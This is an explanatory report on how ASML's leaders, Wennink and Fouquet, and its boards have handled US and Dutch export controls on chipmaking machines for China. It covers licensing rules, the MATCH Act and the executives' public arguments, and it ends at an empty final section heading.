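# ASML's chief executives and board on US and Dutch export controls, to December 2026

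## Who runs ASML, and who decides what it may sell to China?

ASML is a Dutch company, based in Veldhoven near Eindhoven, that makes machines for lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. No other company makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives sales of €32.7 billion for the year, 29.1% of it from customers in China. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have limited what ASML may sell to China, first its EUV machines and later part of its older range. Peter Wennink was chief executive until April 2024, when Christophe Fouquet succeeded him. Neither the chief executive nor the board above him decides whether a restricted machine may leave the Netherlands.

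### What the machines do

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer a lithography machine projects light through a blueprint of the pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature the machine can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of that feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 covers the rest of the optics and process. Finer patterns need a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k1.

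Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older technology, use light with wavelengths of 193 nanometres and up, while EUV machines use light of about 13.5 nanometres. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture. DUV machines still print most of the layers in chips, and chipmakers use both immersion and EUV machines on the same chip.

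The boundary between the two technologies is also less sharp than the wavelengths suggest. With multiple patterning, a chipmaker exposes one layer several times to print finer features than the machine can print in one pass. This takes more masks and process steps than a single EUV exposure, and it lowers yields. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* says that, with this technique, two of ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, are suitable for chips of the 7-nanometre class, or even finer ones. (The "7" names a manufacturing generation, not a measured width.) Withholding EUV therefore makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce but does not rule them out, which is why the argument over ASML's sales did not end with EUV.

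ASML is an attractive point of control because a government that wants to keep EUV out of a country has one exporter to deal with, in one jurisdiction. ASML also sells few machines, 327 lithography machines of all types in 2025. Each machine needs spare parts, software and maintenance for years after delivery, so governments keep some leverage after the sale. According to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*, the Dutch government, under US pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML is a weaker point of control for DUV because it has competitors there, including Nikon of Japan.

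### The two boards

The chief executive chairs ASML's Board of Management, which runs the company and sets its strategy. A separate Supervisory Board of non-executives must approve the strategy, the budget and major investments. Under ASML's *Rules of Procedure of the Supervisory Board* (2026), the Supervisory Board also selects and appoints the executives. Its members must act in the interests of the company and its business, and take account of shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers.

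Shareholders have much less say over ASML's executives than over its Supervisory Board. The agenda for the annual meeting of 22 April 2026 listed the appointment of a new chief technology officer, and the reappointment of the finance and operations chiefs, as "non-voting" items (ASML, 2026). The Supervisory Board only notified shareholders that it intended to make these appointments, while three of its own seats went to a vote.

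Even that vote is limited, because the Supervisory Board makes binding nominations for its own seats, according to *Corporate governance*, another part of ASML's 2025 annual report. To reject a nomination at the first attempt, shareholders need a majority of the votes cast that also represents at least a third of the share capital. The Works Council, which represents employees, has a strengthened right to recommend candidates for a third of the seats. Shareholders can also withdraw confidence in the Supervisory Board, but this dismisses every member at once. Investors who dislike how Fouquet handles export controls cannot vote him out directly.

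The Dutch state has no seat on either board. In February 2026 the only shareholders with disclosed holdings of 3% or more were BlackRock, with 6.83%, and Capital Research and Management Company, with 5.09%. A smaller state holding would not appear in those filings, but it would bring no privileges, since no issued share carries special voting rights. An independent foundation holds an option on preference shares as a defence against hostile bids for ASML. The state's power over ASML's sales comes from export law, which would apply equally to any other company that made the same machines.

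### The people in charge

Wennink and Martin van den Brink, the chief technology officer, left in April 2024. Fouquet, a French physicist born in 1973, succeeded Wennink as chief executive. He had joined ASML in 2008 after working for KLA-Tencor and Applied Materials, two American makers of chip equipment. He held posts in marketing and product management, then ran the Applications business from 2013 to 2018 and the EUV business from 2018 to 2022. He was running the EUV business when the first restriction, on EUV sales to China, was imposed. He then spent two years as chief business officer. He has sat on the Board of Management since 2018.

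Van den Brink's post took longer to fill. Marco Pieters, who joined ASML in 1999 and had headed Applications since 2023, became chief technology officer in October 2025 and joined the Board of Management on 22 April 2026. The board then had six members: the chief executive, Pieters, Roger Dassen (finance), Frédéric Schneider-Maunoury (operations), Wayne Allan (sourcing and procurement) and Jim Koonmen (customers).

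The table gives the Supervisory Board as ASML (2026) listed it in its rotation schedule of the same date.

| Member | Earlier career | Appointed | Term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Andersen (chair) | Chief executive of the shipping group Maersk and of Carlsberg | 2023 | 2027 |
| Terri Kelly (vice chair) | Chief executive of the materials company W.L. Gore | 2018 | 2028 |
| Birgit Conix | Finance chief of Sonova and TUI | 2021 | 2029 |
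| Mark Durcan | Chief executive of the memory-chip maker Micron | 2020 | 2028 |
| Warren East | Chief executive of the chip designer ARM, then of Rolls-Royce | 2020 | 2028 |
| Karien van Gennip | Dutch deputy prime minister and minister; head of ING France and the insurer VGZ | 2025 | 2029 |
| Jack de Kreij | Finance chief of the storage company Vopak | 2023 | 2027 |
| Benjamin Loh | Chief executive of the chip-equipment maker ASM International | 2026 | 2030 |
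| An Steegen | Research posts at IBM Semiconductor and imec; chief executive of Barco | 2022 | 2030 |

Andersen has chaired the board since 2023. His term and De Kreij's end at the 2027 annual meeting. Loh joined the board at the 2026 meeting, when the term of Alexander Everke, a former chief executive of the chip and lighting company ams-OSRAM, ended and he left.

Van Gennip has the closest connection to the state. She was once minister for foreign trade, a portfolio that now includes export licences. However, she was appointed through the Works Council's right of recommendation, and ASML classes her, like all her colleagues, as independent. De Kreij began at the Dutch finance ministry in the 1980s. Chip industry experience is more common, and Durcan, East, Loh and Steegen all have it. Loh's is perhaps the most relevant, since he was running ASM International when the Dutch licensing rules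 of 2023 took effect, and those rules also cover equipment for depositing thin films on wafers.

The Supervisory Board's role in ASML's response to export controls is harder to establish. In its report for 2025, it described export controls and tariffs as an area of focus, which it "closely followed" and discussed with the executives. It held a special session on geopolitics with outside experts. It also advised the executives on scenarios, risk, dealings with stakeholders and advocacy, which means it had a part in how ASML makes its case to governments. The report does not include the advice or a view on any particular restriction. In an interview printed alongside it, Andersen expected geopolitics to remain challenging and called it "a situation we have managed well in the past". The members have otherwise said little in public on the subject, and the chief executives have argued the company's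 case.

### How a sale gets its licence

The basic Dutch export rule for chipmaking equipment is the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial order published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. It took effect on 1 September 2023 and bars anyone from exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands to outside the EU without a licence from the minister responsible for foreign trade.

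The order covers DUV machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated by a version of the Rayleigh formula with k1 fixed at 0.25, and that have an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. (Overlay is how precisely the machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer.) With 193-nanometre light, the 45-nanometre test requires a numerical aperture of at least about 1.07. No lens can exceed 1 in air, so only immersion machines meet the test at that wavelength. The overlay limit initially restricted the order to the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. In September 2024 the government added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i by introducing a second overlay band that runs up to 2.40 nanometres.

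The Dutch government stressed in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that such measures apply to products, not companies. That is legally correct, but in practice the bands closely follow the divisions in ASML's own catalogue.

To get a licence, ASML applies to Dutch Customs and names the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the customer will use the machine. The application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, also has an option for a trial application. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, described the system as case-by-case assessment and "not an export ban". Some evidence supports that description. The trade minister told the Tweede Kamer in the 2023–24 session that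 the government had already granted several licences for China, and that one licence can cover several shipments.

The minister can attach conditions to a licence, however, and can revoke it if the exporter breaks them or if the application contained false information. The minister can also revoke it for reasons of national foreign and security policy, so ASML can lose a licence without having done anything wrong.

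The government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer that licensing also covers the specially designed parts, software and technology that ASML exports to keep these machines running. The current list, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), includes equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by as little as 1%. The same order reflects a change of legal basis in November 2025, when the newer immersion machines moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list while the older ones stayed on the Dutch one. Dutch authorities still handle the licences, but the Dutch government can no longer drop the requirement for the newer machines on its own.

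American law can also apply to a machine made in Veldhoven. *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* reported that a US rule covered one of ASML's immersion models if it contained American-made parts. US rules limit the support that "US persons", a category that includes American citizens, may give to advanced chip factories in China, even where the equipment is not American. This limit applies personally to two of ASML's six executives, Allan and Koonmen, who are US nationals. The US also requires licences for dealings with certain Chinese companies.

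In September 2024 the Netherlands took over some licensing decisions from the United States by placing its own controls on two ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML had previously needed a US licence to ship them to the Chinese factories that the American rule covered, but would now apply to the Dutch government instead. ASML's *Announcement* (2024) cites the relevant provision of the US export regulations, which does not apply where the exporting country controls the same machine. ASML called the Dutch move "a technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook. The arrangement depends on Washington continuing to defer to Dutch controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would make that deference conditional on allies matching American controls.

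ASML's leaders choose which machines to develop, which unrestricted models to offer Chinese customers, and whether to apply for an export licence. They could also turn down a sale that the government would allow. They do not set the technical thresholds or decide the outcome of an application. ASML states in its list of business risks that "we do not control the licensing process or approval criteria". On those matters its leaders can only try to persuade ministers and officials. Their duty is to the company, while the government is responsible for weighing ASML's sales against national security.

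## How did Peter Wennink and Martin van den Brink respond to the first restrictions?

ASML said very little during the dispute over an EUV machine ordered by a customer in China. From late 2022, Peter Wennink argued publicly against extending the restrictions beyond EUV, while the company promised to comply and told investors that the cost would be small. Martin van den Brink matters to this history mainly because he led the technical work behind the machines that governments restricted.

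### Van den Brink and the EUV monopoly

Van den Brink joined ASML in 1984, when the Dutch electronics group Philips and ASM International set it up as a joint venture, and he led its technology work for most of the time EUV was in development. Baazil and Koc (2025) write in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world") that EUV took about twenty years of research and billions of dollars to develop. The early work took place in an American laboratory, but many American scientists doubted that EUV was feasible. ASML put all its resources into EUV, while its competitors chose to refine older methods. When ASML's machine reached the market in 2016, no American company had anything comparable to sell.

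The machine's more than 100,000 parts come from hundreds of companies in over twenty countries, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a custom laser from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The programme Van den Brink led gave ASML a monopoly, but also left it dependent on American-made parts that the US government could threaten to withhold.

### The EUV machine that never left

The first restriction concerned one EUV machine, worth about $150 million, that a Chinese customer had ordered. ASML has never named the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker.

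Sources differ on whether ASML ever had permission to ship an EUV machine to China. Reuters, in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the Dutch government granted a licence in 2018. Reuters also checked the Dutch foreign ministry's public licence database, which showed that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and that no new one followed in the next eight weeks. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, also writes that the government approved the licence in 2018 and declined to renew it. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, writes that EUV machines "have never been exportable to China", and Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, attributes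 the ban to American rules of 2019.

The Reuters account is the best supported because part of it rests on an official record. It also explains why the United States had to lobby. The US Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see whether American components made up more than 25% of its value, the level at which Washington could have required a US licence. One of Reuters' sources said they did not. ASML's statement that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China fits either version. The company most likely had permission for some months, but it lapsed before ASML delivered a machine.

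American officials lobbied the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks, and in June 2019 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House and left with a classified analysis. Baazil and Koc, who know its contents, write that it described Chinese chips as several generations behind and warned that an EUV machine would let China close the gap at once, with military consequences. They add that the Americans told Rutte that Cymer's laser would stop reaching the Netherlands if he made the wrong choice. The licence had expired eighteen days before the visit, so the visit can only have affected its renewal. The US ambassador confirmed in January 2020 that Washington wanted to discourage such exports, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

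ASML said little in public. In January 2020 it told Reuters that it was still waiting for a decision on a new application, and declined to comment further. It still expected its Chinese sales to grow that year because it could continue shipping older machines. It had said more in April 2019, when the newspaper Financieele Dagblad linked a theft of its trade secrets to Chinese espionage. A US jury had found that XTAL, a rival, had misappropriated the secrets. ASML (2019) rejected the idea of a "national conspiracy" and blamed "a handful of our own employees based in Silicon Valley". It was disputing a Chinese threat to its technology while American officials were pressing a related argument on the Dutch government.

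### Wennink's case against a wider ban

By March 2021, pressure was building to extend the restrictions beyond EUV. That month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that Washington coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption of refusal for both EUV and DUV export licences, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. In October 2022 the United States announced its own broad controls on chip technology for China and pressed the Dutch to follow.

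Wennink responded in a December 2022 interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC. The English versions differ in tone, but in both he treated the EUV ban as a concession ASML had already made. Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022) quotes him as saying that ASML "has already sacrificed". In Bloomberg's translation, published in Caixin's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022), he said the company "has already surrendered" and had "given up enough".

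Wennink's complaint was partly about consistency. American companies could sell Chinese customers chips made with EUV machines, while ASML could not sell the machines. "American chip manufacturers have no problem with China as a customer," he said, as quoted in van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*. The aim in the analysis given to Rutte, however, was to stop China from making advanced chips itself. Allowing the chip sales would have been odd if the aim had been to keep such chips out of Chinese hands, but a Chinese company that buys a chip still depends on the seller for the next one, whereas one with an EUV machine can produce its own for years.

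Wennink also argued that American toolmakers had profited from the EUV ban. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely more heavily on multiple patterning, in which each extra exposure requires more deposition (laying down thin films) and etching (removing the unwanted parts of them). American companies supply most of the advanced equipment for those steps. Wennink told NRC that they earned more than 25% of their revenue in China, compared with 15% for ASML, though these figures do not show how much of the difference the ban caused. Van der Lugt supports the complaint about uneven treatment, writing that the American measures of October 2022 initially left out etching equipment and that Washington added it only after Dutch companies objected.

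That episode shows a weakness in arguing from fairness, since a government can meet the objection by restricting the Americans too, which doesn't help ASML's sales. Wennink's doubts about whether the bans worked were a broader objection, because they counted against any ban. Techzine's *ASML CEO questions export restrictions* reported that he had questioned in the NRC interview whether withholding EUV achieved its purpose. In January 2023 he told Bloomberg that Chinese chipmakers wanted foreign machines because they had to compete with global rivals. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023), though he conceded that this would take time. Asia Times quoted him as also saying in the interview that the more pressure China faced, the more likely it was to "double up" its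 efforts.

On an earnings call that month, Wennink described an industry "bifurcating into blocs" as governments tightened export controls and paid for chip factories at home. Meyer (2023), in *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese production*, noted that ASML would benefit for a while, since a less efficient industry needs more machines. Wennink admitted this, calling the drive for technological sovereignty positive on balance, "but that's a bit selfish". He also warned that a broad DUV ban could disrupt supplies for cars, computers, smartphones and energy infrastructure, because DUV machines make the ordinary chips they all use.

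### The Dutch DUV rules

Reports of an agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan appeared at the end of January 2023. ASML had no representatives at the talks between the US and Dutch governments, which Wennink called "geopolitical, not geobusiness". He said the company was still "definitely part of the discussion" and that its job was to make sure people understood how the industry worked. ASML (2023) expected the measures to focus on advanced chipmaking and noted that its Chinese business was mostly in mature chips. It also promised to keep informing the authorities about the likely effects of the rules while they wrote them.

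The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) said the company had received no exact definition of the "most advanced" immersion machines that would need a licence. ASML took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which it had labelled "critical immersion" at an investor day the previous November. The rules, published on 30 June and in effect from 1 September, set the same threshold, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed. The two statements do not show whether ASML helped to shape that definition or officials adopted a division that the industry already used.

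Both times ASML expected no material effect on its finances. In March it added that customers making mature chips were "well served" by its less advanced immersion machines, which stayed free of Dutch controls. Van der Lugt calls those slightly older models the company's cash cows.

In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some of them, for a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. Van der Lugt explains that it did so by lowering the 25% threshold for American content to zero, and argues that this overruled a Dutch decision only four months old. ASML's response was milder. It expected the measures to change the regional split of its sales in the medium to long term, but not its overall outlook, according to its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement*. It also sought clarification from the American authorities.

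This calm can be reconciled with Wennink's claim that ASML had sacrificed enough, because ASML had a waiting list of around two years in early 2023 and could probably sell any machine barred from China to another buyer. If so, ASML lost less money than the word "sacrificed" suggests, at least while demand exceeded supply.

### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for two of the company's best DUV models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It said this affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure, and put the price of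 each machine at €80 million to €90 million.

The licence covered shipments in 2023, and Chinese customers had already heard that they should not expect licences for these models from 1 January 2024, as ThePrint (2024) reported. The revocation therefore stopped permitted sales shortly before they were due to end. ASML did not protest in its statement and repeated its commitment to comply with the law.

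ASML had more at stake by then, because it expected Chinese customers to account for almost half its sales in the second half of 2023, compared with the 15% that Wennink had cited a year earlier. In his message in the 2023 annual report, reproduced by TechPowerUp, Wennink attributed this partly to a backlog from the previous two years, when Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they had ordered because global demand exceeded supply. Chinese buyers who knew that the rules were tightening also had good reason to take delivery quickly.

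### Servicing, and a dispute about "ideology"

Earlier measures had limited what ASML could sell, but in April 2024, the month Wennink retired, the Biden administration pressed for limits on servicing too. Lim cited reports that it wanted the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls applied, and that it was sending Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls, to the Netherlands.

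Wennink spoke more freely about the dispute in July, in an interview with the Dutch radio station BNR that Sterling (2024) reported in *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue*. He said the arguments over chips rested on ideology instead of facts, content or numbers, and he expected the conflict to last for decades. He also said that ASML had had customers and staff in China for thirty years, "so you also have obligations". That point applies especially to servicing, where a customer depends on the supplier long after the sale.

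Wennink saw his job as balancing the interests of everyone with a stake in ASML, and complained that ideology "cuts straight through that". Techzine's *Former ASML CEO Wennink* puts part of the blame on the Dutch government, which thwarted this work by accepting the American demands. But his complaint about ideology does not address the security case that Washington had made to Rutte in 2019. That case may have been wrong or exaggerated, but it included claims about Chinese capabilities that could be checked against evidence. The document setting it out was classified, so Wennink may never have seen it.

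Wennink thought that people in Washington had perhaps sometimes seen him as "a friend of China". He replied that he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. To show that he had been balanced, he said he had lobbied against overly tight restrictions but had also complained to high-ranking Chinese politicians when he felt that ASML's intellectual property was not being respected. If his account of these complaints is accurate, ASML was more willing to raise the subject with Beijing in private than its 2019 public statement suggests.

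### The reported private dealings with Washington

In November 2025, Baazil and Koc, who covered ASML for Bloomberg News, published a book that gives a less flattering picture of the company's diplomacy. One chapter is about a broken gentlemen's agreement and the anger it caused in the White House. The next is about an "extraordinary proposal", made as the Americans lost patience and ASML played "on several boards".

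In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML denied the allegations, calling any reference to an offer by ASML to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". It said the same of any claim that it "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with the Dutch, American or any other government. The company had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were "highly inaccurate", and had reserved the right to take further action.

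Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, without publishing their names. Their book also contains some on-the-record interviews, and they say every important revelation rests on several sources from more than one side. ASML did not cooperate with them. *ASML deserved better* (Van der Lugt, 2025) dismisses the gentlemen's agreement story as thinly sourced and argues that governments, not companies, are responsible for export policy. The wording of ASML's denial also matters, because a company can deny that it knowingly broke an agreement even if the other side believed that it had. Informal agreements are especially open to such disputes.

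According to the same source, ASML employees also told Dutch officials they could shut down machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. The notes to *Klem tussen Amerika en China*, a Betrouwbare Bronnen interview with Baazil, describe Wennink as wanting to protect ASML's monopoly and keep politicians out as far as possible. According to the notes, he also insulted his hosts at the White House. They give no details of the incident and get Fouquet's first name wrong, so they are weak evidence of anything beyond a reputation for bluntness.

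### Wennink's later criticism of Europe

In 2024 Wennink had objected to Washington's reasoning, saying that politics was overriding the facts. By November 2026, when the MATCH Act was threatening to extend the bans to less advanced machines and to maintenance, his complaint had shifted to Europe's passivity. He said on the podcast De Atlantische Blik that the Americans had grasped ASML's strategic importance about ten years earlier, before the Netherlands and the rest of Europe did. He said Europe should have used far more of its political weight and told others, in effect, "ASML is ours, hands off", according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026).

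Van der Lugt had made a similar case in 2024, describing the largest EU countries as more worried about their car industries. One obstacle was that export control is legally a matter for national governments. Van der Lugt argued that the American rule of October 2023 had overridden the Dutch one and so turned the dispute into a trade matter, which falls to the EU. The EU could then have considered its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for responding to economic pressure from other countries.

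Wennink called ASML's machines European technology and listed German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English contributions. He left out the American ones, but said Europe and the United States needed each other. According to Baazil and Koc, the Americans had relied on Europe's dependence in 2019, because without Cymer's laser, EUV production would have stopped for every customer, not only the one in China.

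## What has Christophe Fouquet argued and done since April 2024?

Christophe Fouquet has kept to Wennink's policy of obeying the restrictions while arguing against new ones, but he has been blunter than Wennink about American motives. By November 2026 he was suggesting that governments, as a rule of thumb, keep the newest machines out of China and let ASML sell the older ones there. By then the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would stop many of those sales.

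### "Economically motivated"

Fouquet said in 2024 that people should not expect a change of course, which was unsurprising because he had sat on the Board of Management with Wennink for six years. But his tone changed. In September 2024 he called the American restrictions "economically motivated". *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned guide to the MATCH Act, quotes him as saying that the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make. Wennink had pointed out that American toolmakers profited from the EUV ban, but Fouquet was suggesting that profit was a large part of the reason for US policy.

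Later American decisions gave this charge some support. According to the same guide, the United States extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies in September 2025, then suspended the new rule for a year in November as part of a truce with China. In December it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, and weeks later it formalised a 25% charge on the revenue. Washington's willingness to bargain with its controls gives reason to doubt how vital they are. But these decisions show only that it had commercial aims as well as security ones. Neither Fouquet's remark nor Wennink's complaint about ideology answered the security case itself.

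Also in September 2024, the Netherlands took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the United States. The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU, so it formally covers more sales than the American rule, which applied only to certain factories in China. ASML still treated the change as a technicality, and it had some reason to prefer applying to its own government.

In October 2024 Fouquet predicted more American pressure. It came on 2 December, when the United States added about 140 names to its Entity List, which restricts supplies to listed organisations, and put controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. By March 2025 he was urging Europe to decide for itself. Washington could have answered Wennink's complaint about unequal treatment by restricting American companies too, but that would not have settled Fouquet's claim about who has the right to decide.

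### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act is the most direct challenge yet to that right. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) lists original cosponsors from both parties, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China. Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

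The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets this timetable for the US officials in charge of export controls and foreign policy.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start pressing allied governments to adopt matching controls |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered |
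| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks, including possible incentives for allies |
| 150 days | Certify that all allied supplier countries have matched the controls, or name those that have not and extend US control to their machines |
| 240 days | Latest date for that decision, if the officials use a one-time 90-day waiver |

The officials could use the waiver only if an allied government was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

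Some of the bill's limits would apply to the whole of China. These cover equipment that China cannot make in high volume to the market leader's standard, and specifically include all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The bill would replace the Dutch rules' overlay limits and case-by-case licensing with a general policy of refusal, for servicing as well as sales. It exempts existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered outside China and the other "countries of concern".

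The bill would also restrict factories in China that make advanced chips, and any factory that certain companies own or have ever owned. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* names five chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC. The House text adds Chinese makers of chip equipment, and the affiliates and joint-venture partners of all these companies. These factories would lose access to any item that US export law covers or could be made to cover, not only immersion machines, so the ban could include ASML's simpler DUV machines and their spare parts.

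The US has an extremely broad legal basis for controlling a Dutch machine. Its jurisdiction could reach any foreign product that contains controlled American content, in any amount, or chips presumably designed or made using American technology. It is hard to think of a modern lithography machine that would fall outside these criteria. US officials could also restrict how foreign companies use essential American components, the same kind of leverage as in the reported 2019 warning about Cymer's lasers.

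The definition of servicing is equally broad. It includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice, so ASML could not avoid the ban by having engineers in Veldhoven help Chinese customers by telephone.

If the Netherlands adopted all the controls itself, the United States could lift its own controls on Dutch exports, but would have to reimpose them if the Dutch later weakened theirs. The Dutch government could therefore choose who enforced the policy but would have very little say in its content, and ASML would lose the sales either way. The House text would expire after five years, while the Senate version, according to the unsigned guide, has no end date.

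The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April 2026. According to the guide, the vote was 36 to 8, and the new text made two concessions to industry. It dropped a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching equipment and softened the presumption against licences for servicing. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributed the cuts to objections from allies and American technology companies, but reported that the China-wide restriction on immersion DUV machines remained. ASML, the largest supplier of those machines, declined to comment at the time.

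### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that Chinese companies can get round rules that depend on who the buyer is. Ricketts described the existing controls as a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing bypasses through front companies (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). Chipmakers could also buy machines for an older factory, where the rules are looser, and later move them to a more advanced one. A countrywide ban would make the buyer's identity and stated purpose matter much less.

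The sponsors also want allies to stop selling what American companies may not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says the bill would close "the allied gap" in the controls. This is partly a security argument, since a ban achieves little if China can buy the same equipment elsewhere. But Ricketts also complained that the current position "puts American companies last" and promised them a level playing field, which partly confirms what Fouquet said in 2024. The sponsors are open about their commercial motive, but they also make a security argument that would still need an answer if American companies had nothing to gain.

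Supporters of limits on servicing expect them to have a large effect. The unsigned guide cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that a servicing cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion machines within about a year. Unlike a sales ban, a cut-off would affect machines that Chinese companies already own.

A law would also be harder to undo than the present regulations. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no future president could loosen the controls alone. ASML would gain less from persuading officials, who would no longer have the discretion to grant its requests.

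### Fouquet's "generation gap"

Fouquet warned in May and September 2026 that excessive limits would push China to build rival tools. Wennink had said much the same in January 2023. ASML has also repeatedly called the MATCH Act a bad idea and argued that a forced blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

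Fouquet also described which restrictions he could accept. In an interview with Semafor on 25 November 2026, he argued for preserving a "generation gap" by selling China older technology but withholding the newest. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) gives more details from the interview, which it attributes to the podcast *Future Proof*. Fouquet said that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips because it lacked EUV. The DUV machines ASML sells there use a platform from 2015, and the company has completed eight generations since. In his view, keeping a reasonable gap serves long-term competition better than cutting China off.

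This is a departure from Wennink, who had doubted whether withholding EUV achieved its purpose. Fouquet treats the EUV ban as a success and uses it to argue that governments need not go further. ASML can take this position more easily in 2026 because it has plenty of other customers for its EUV machines. It delivered 44 in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and aims for more than 80 in 2027.

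The sponsors see China's inability to make comparable lithography machines as a reason to withhold foreign ones, whereas Fouquet thinks continued sales weaken China's incentive to develop its own. He has to explain why a DUV ban would produce a Chinese competitor when, by his own account, the EUV ban has left China more than a decade behind. One possible answer is that DUV machines are much simpler, so Chinese engineers would need less time to copy them. If so, his warning is plausible for DUV but gives much less reason to relax the EUV ban.

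His argument is weaker where he measures the gap by the age of the machines, because governments care about the chips they make. Fouquet accepts that multiple patterning lets a customer make some advanced chips on an old machine, at a higher cost. He also conceded to Semafor that machines already in China can help make AI chips. That concession does not defeat his position, since slower and more expensive production may be all that a government can achieve. But it means that selling older machines carries a security risk, which he has to weigh against the danger of encouraging Chinese rivals.

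At a forum in November 2026, with the US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg present, Fouquet opposed ending maintenance of DUV machines in China. He said the machines would keep running if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). The same article says he regards servicing as a central source of ASML's influence. Once Chinese factories learned to maintain the machines themselves, they would keep that ability even if the policy changed.

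Fouquet and CNAS therefore disagree about how long an immersion machine keeps working well without its maker's support, which can be tested. Both could be partly right if performance fell sharply in the first year and recovered as local technicians gained experience. ASML knows more than anyone about how its machines fail, but it also earns steady income from servicing them, so Fouquet's prediction needs independent evidence.

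### The accusation about an EUV machine

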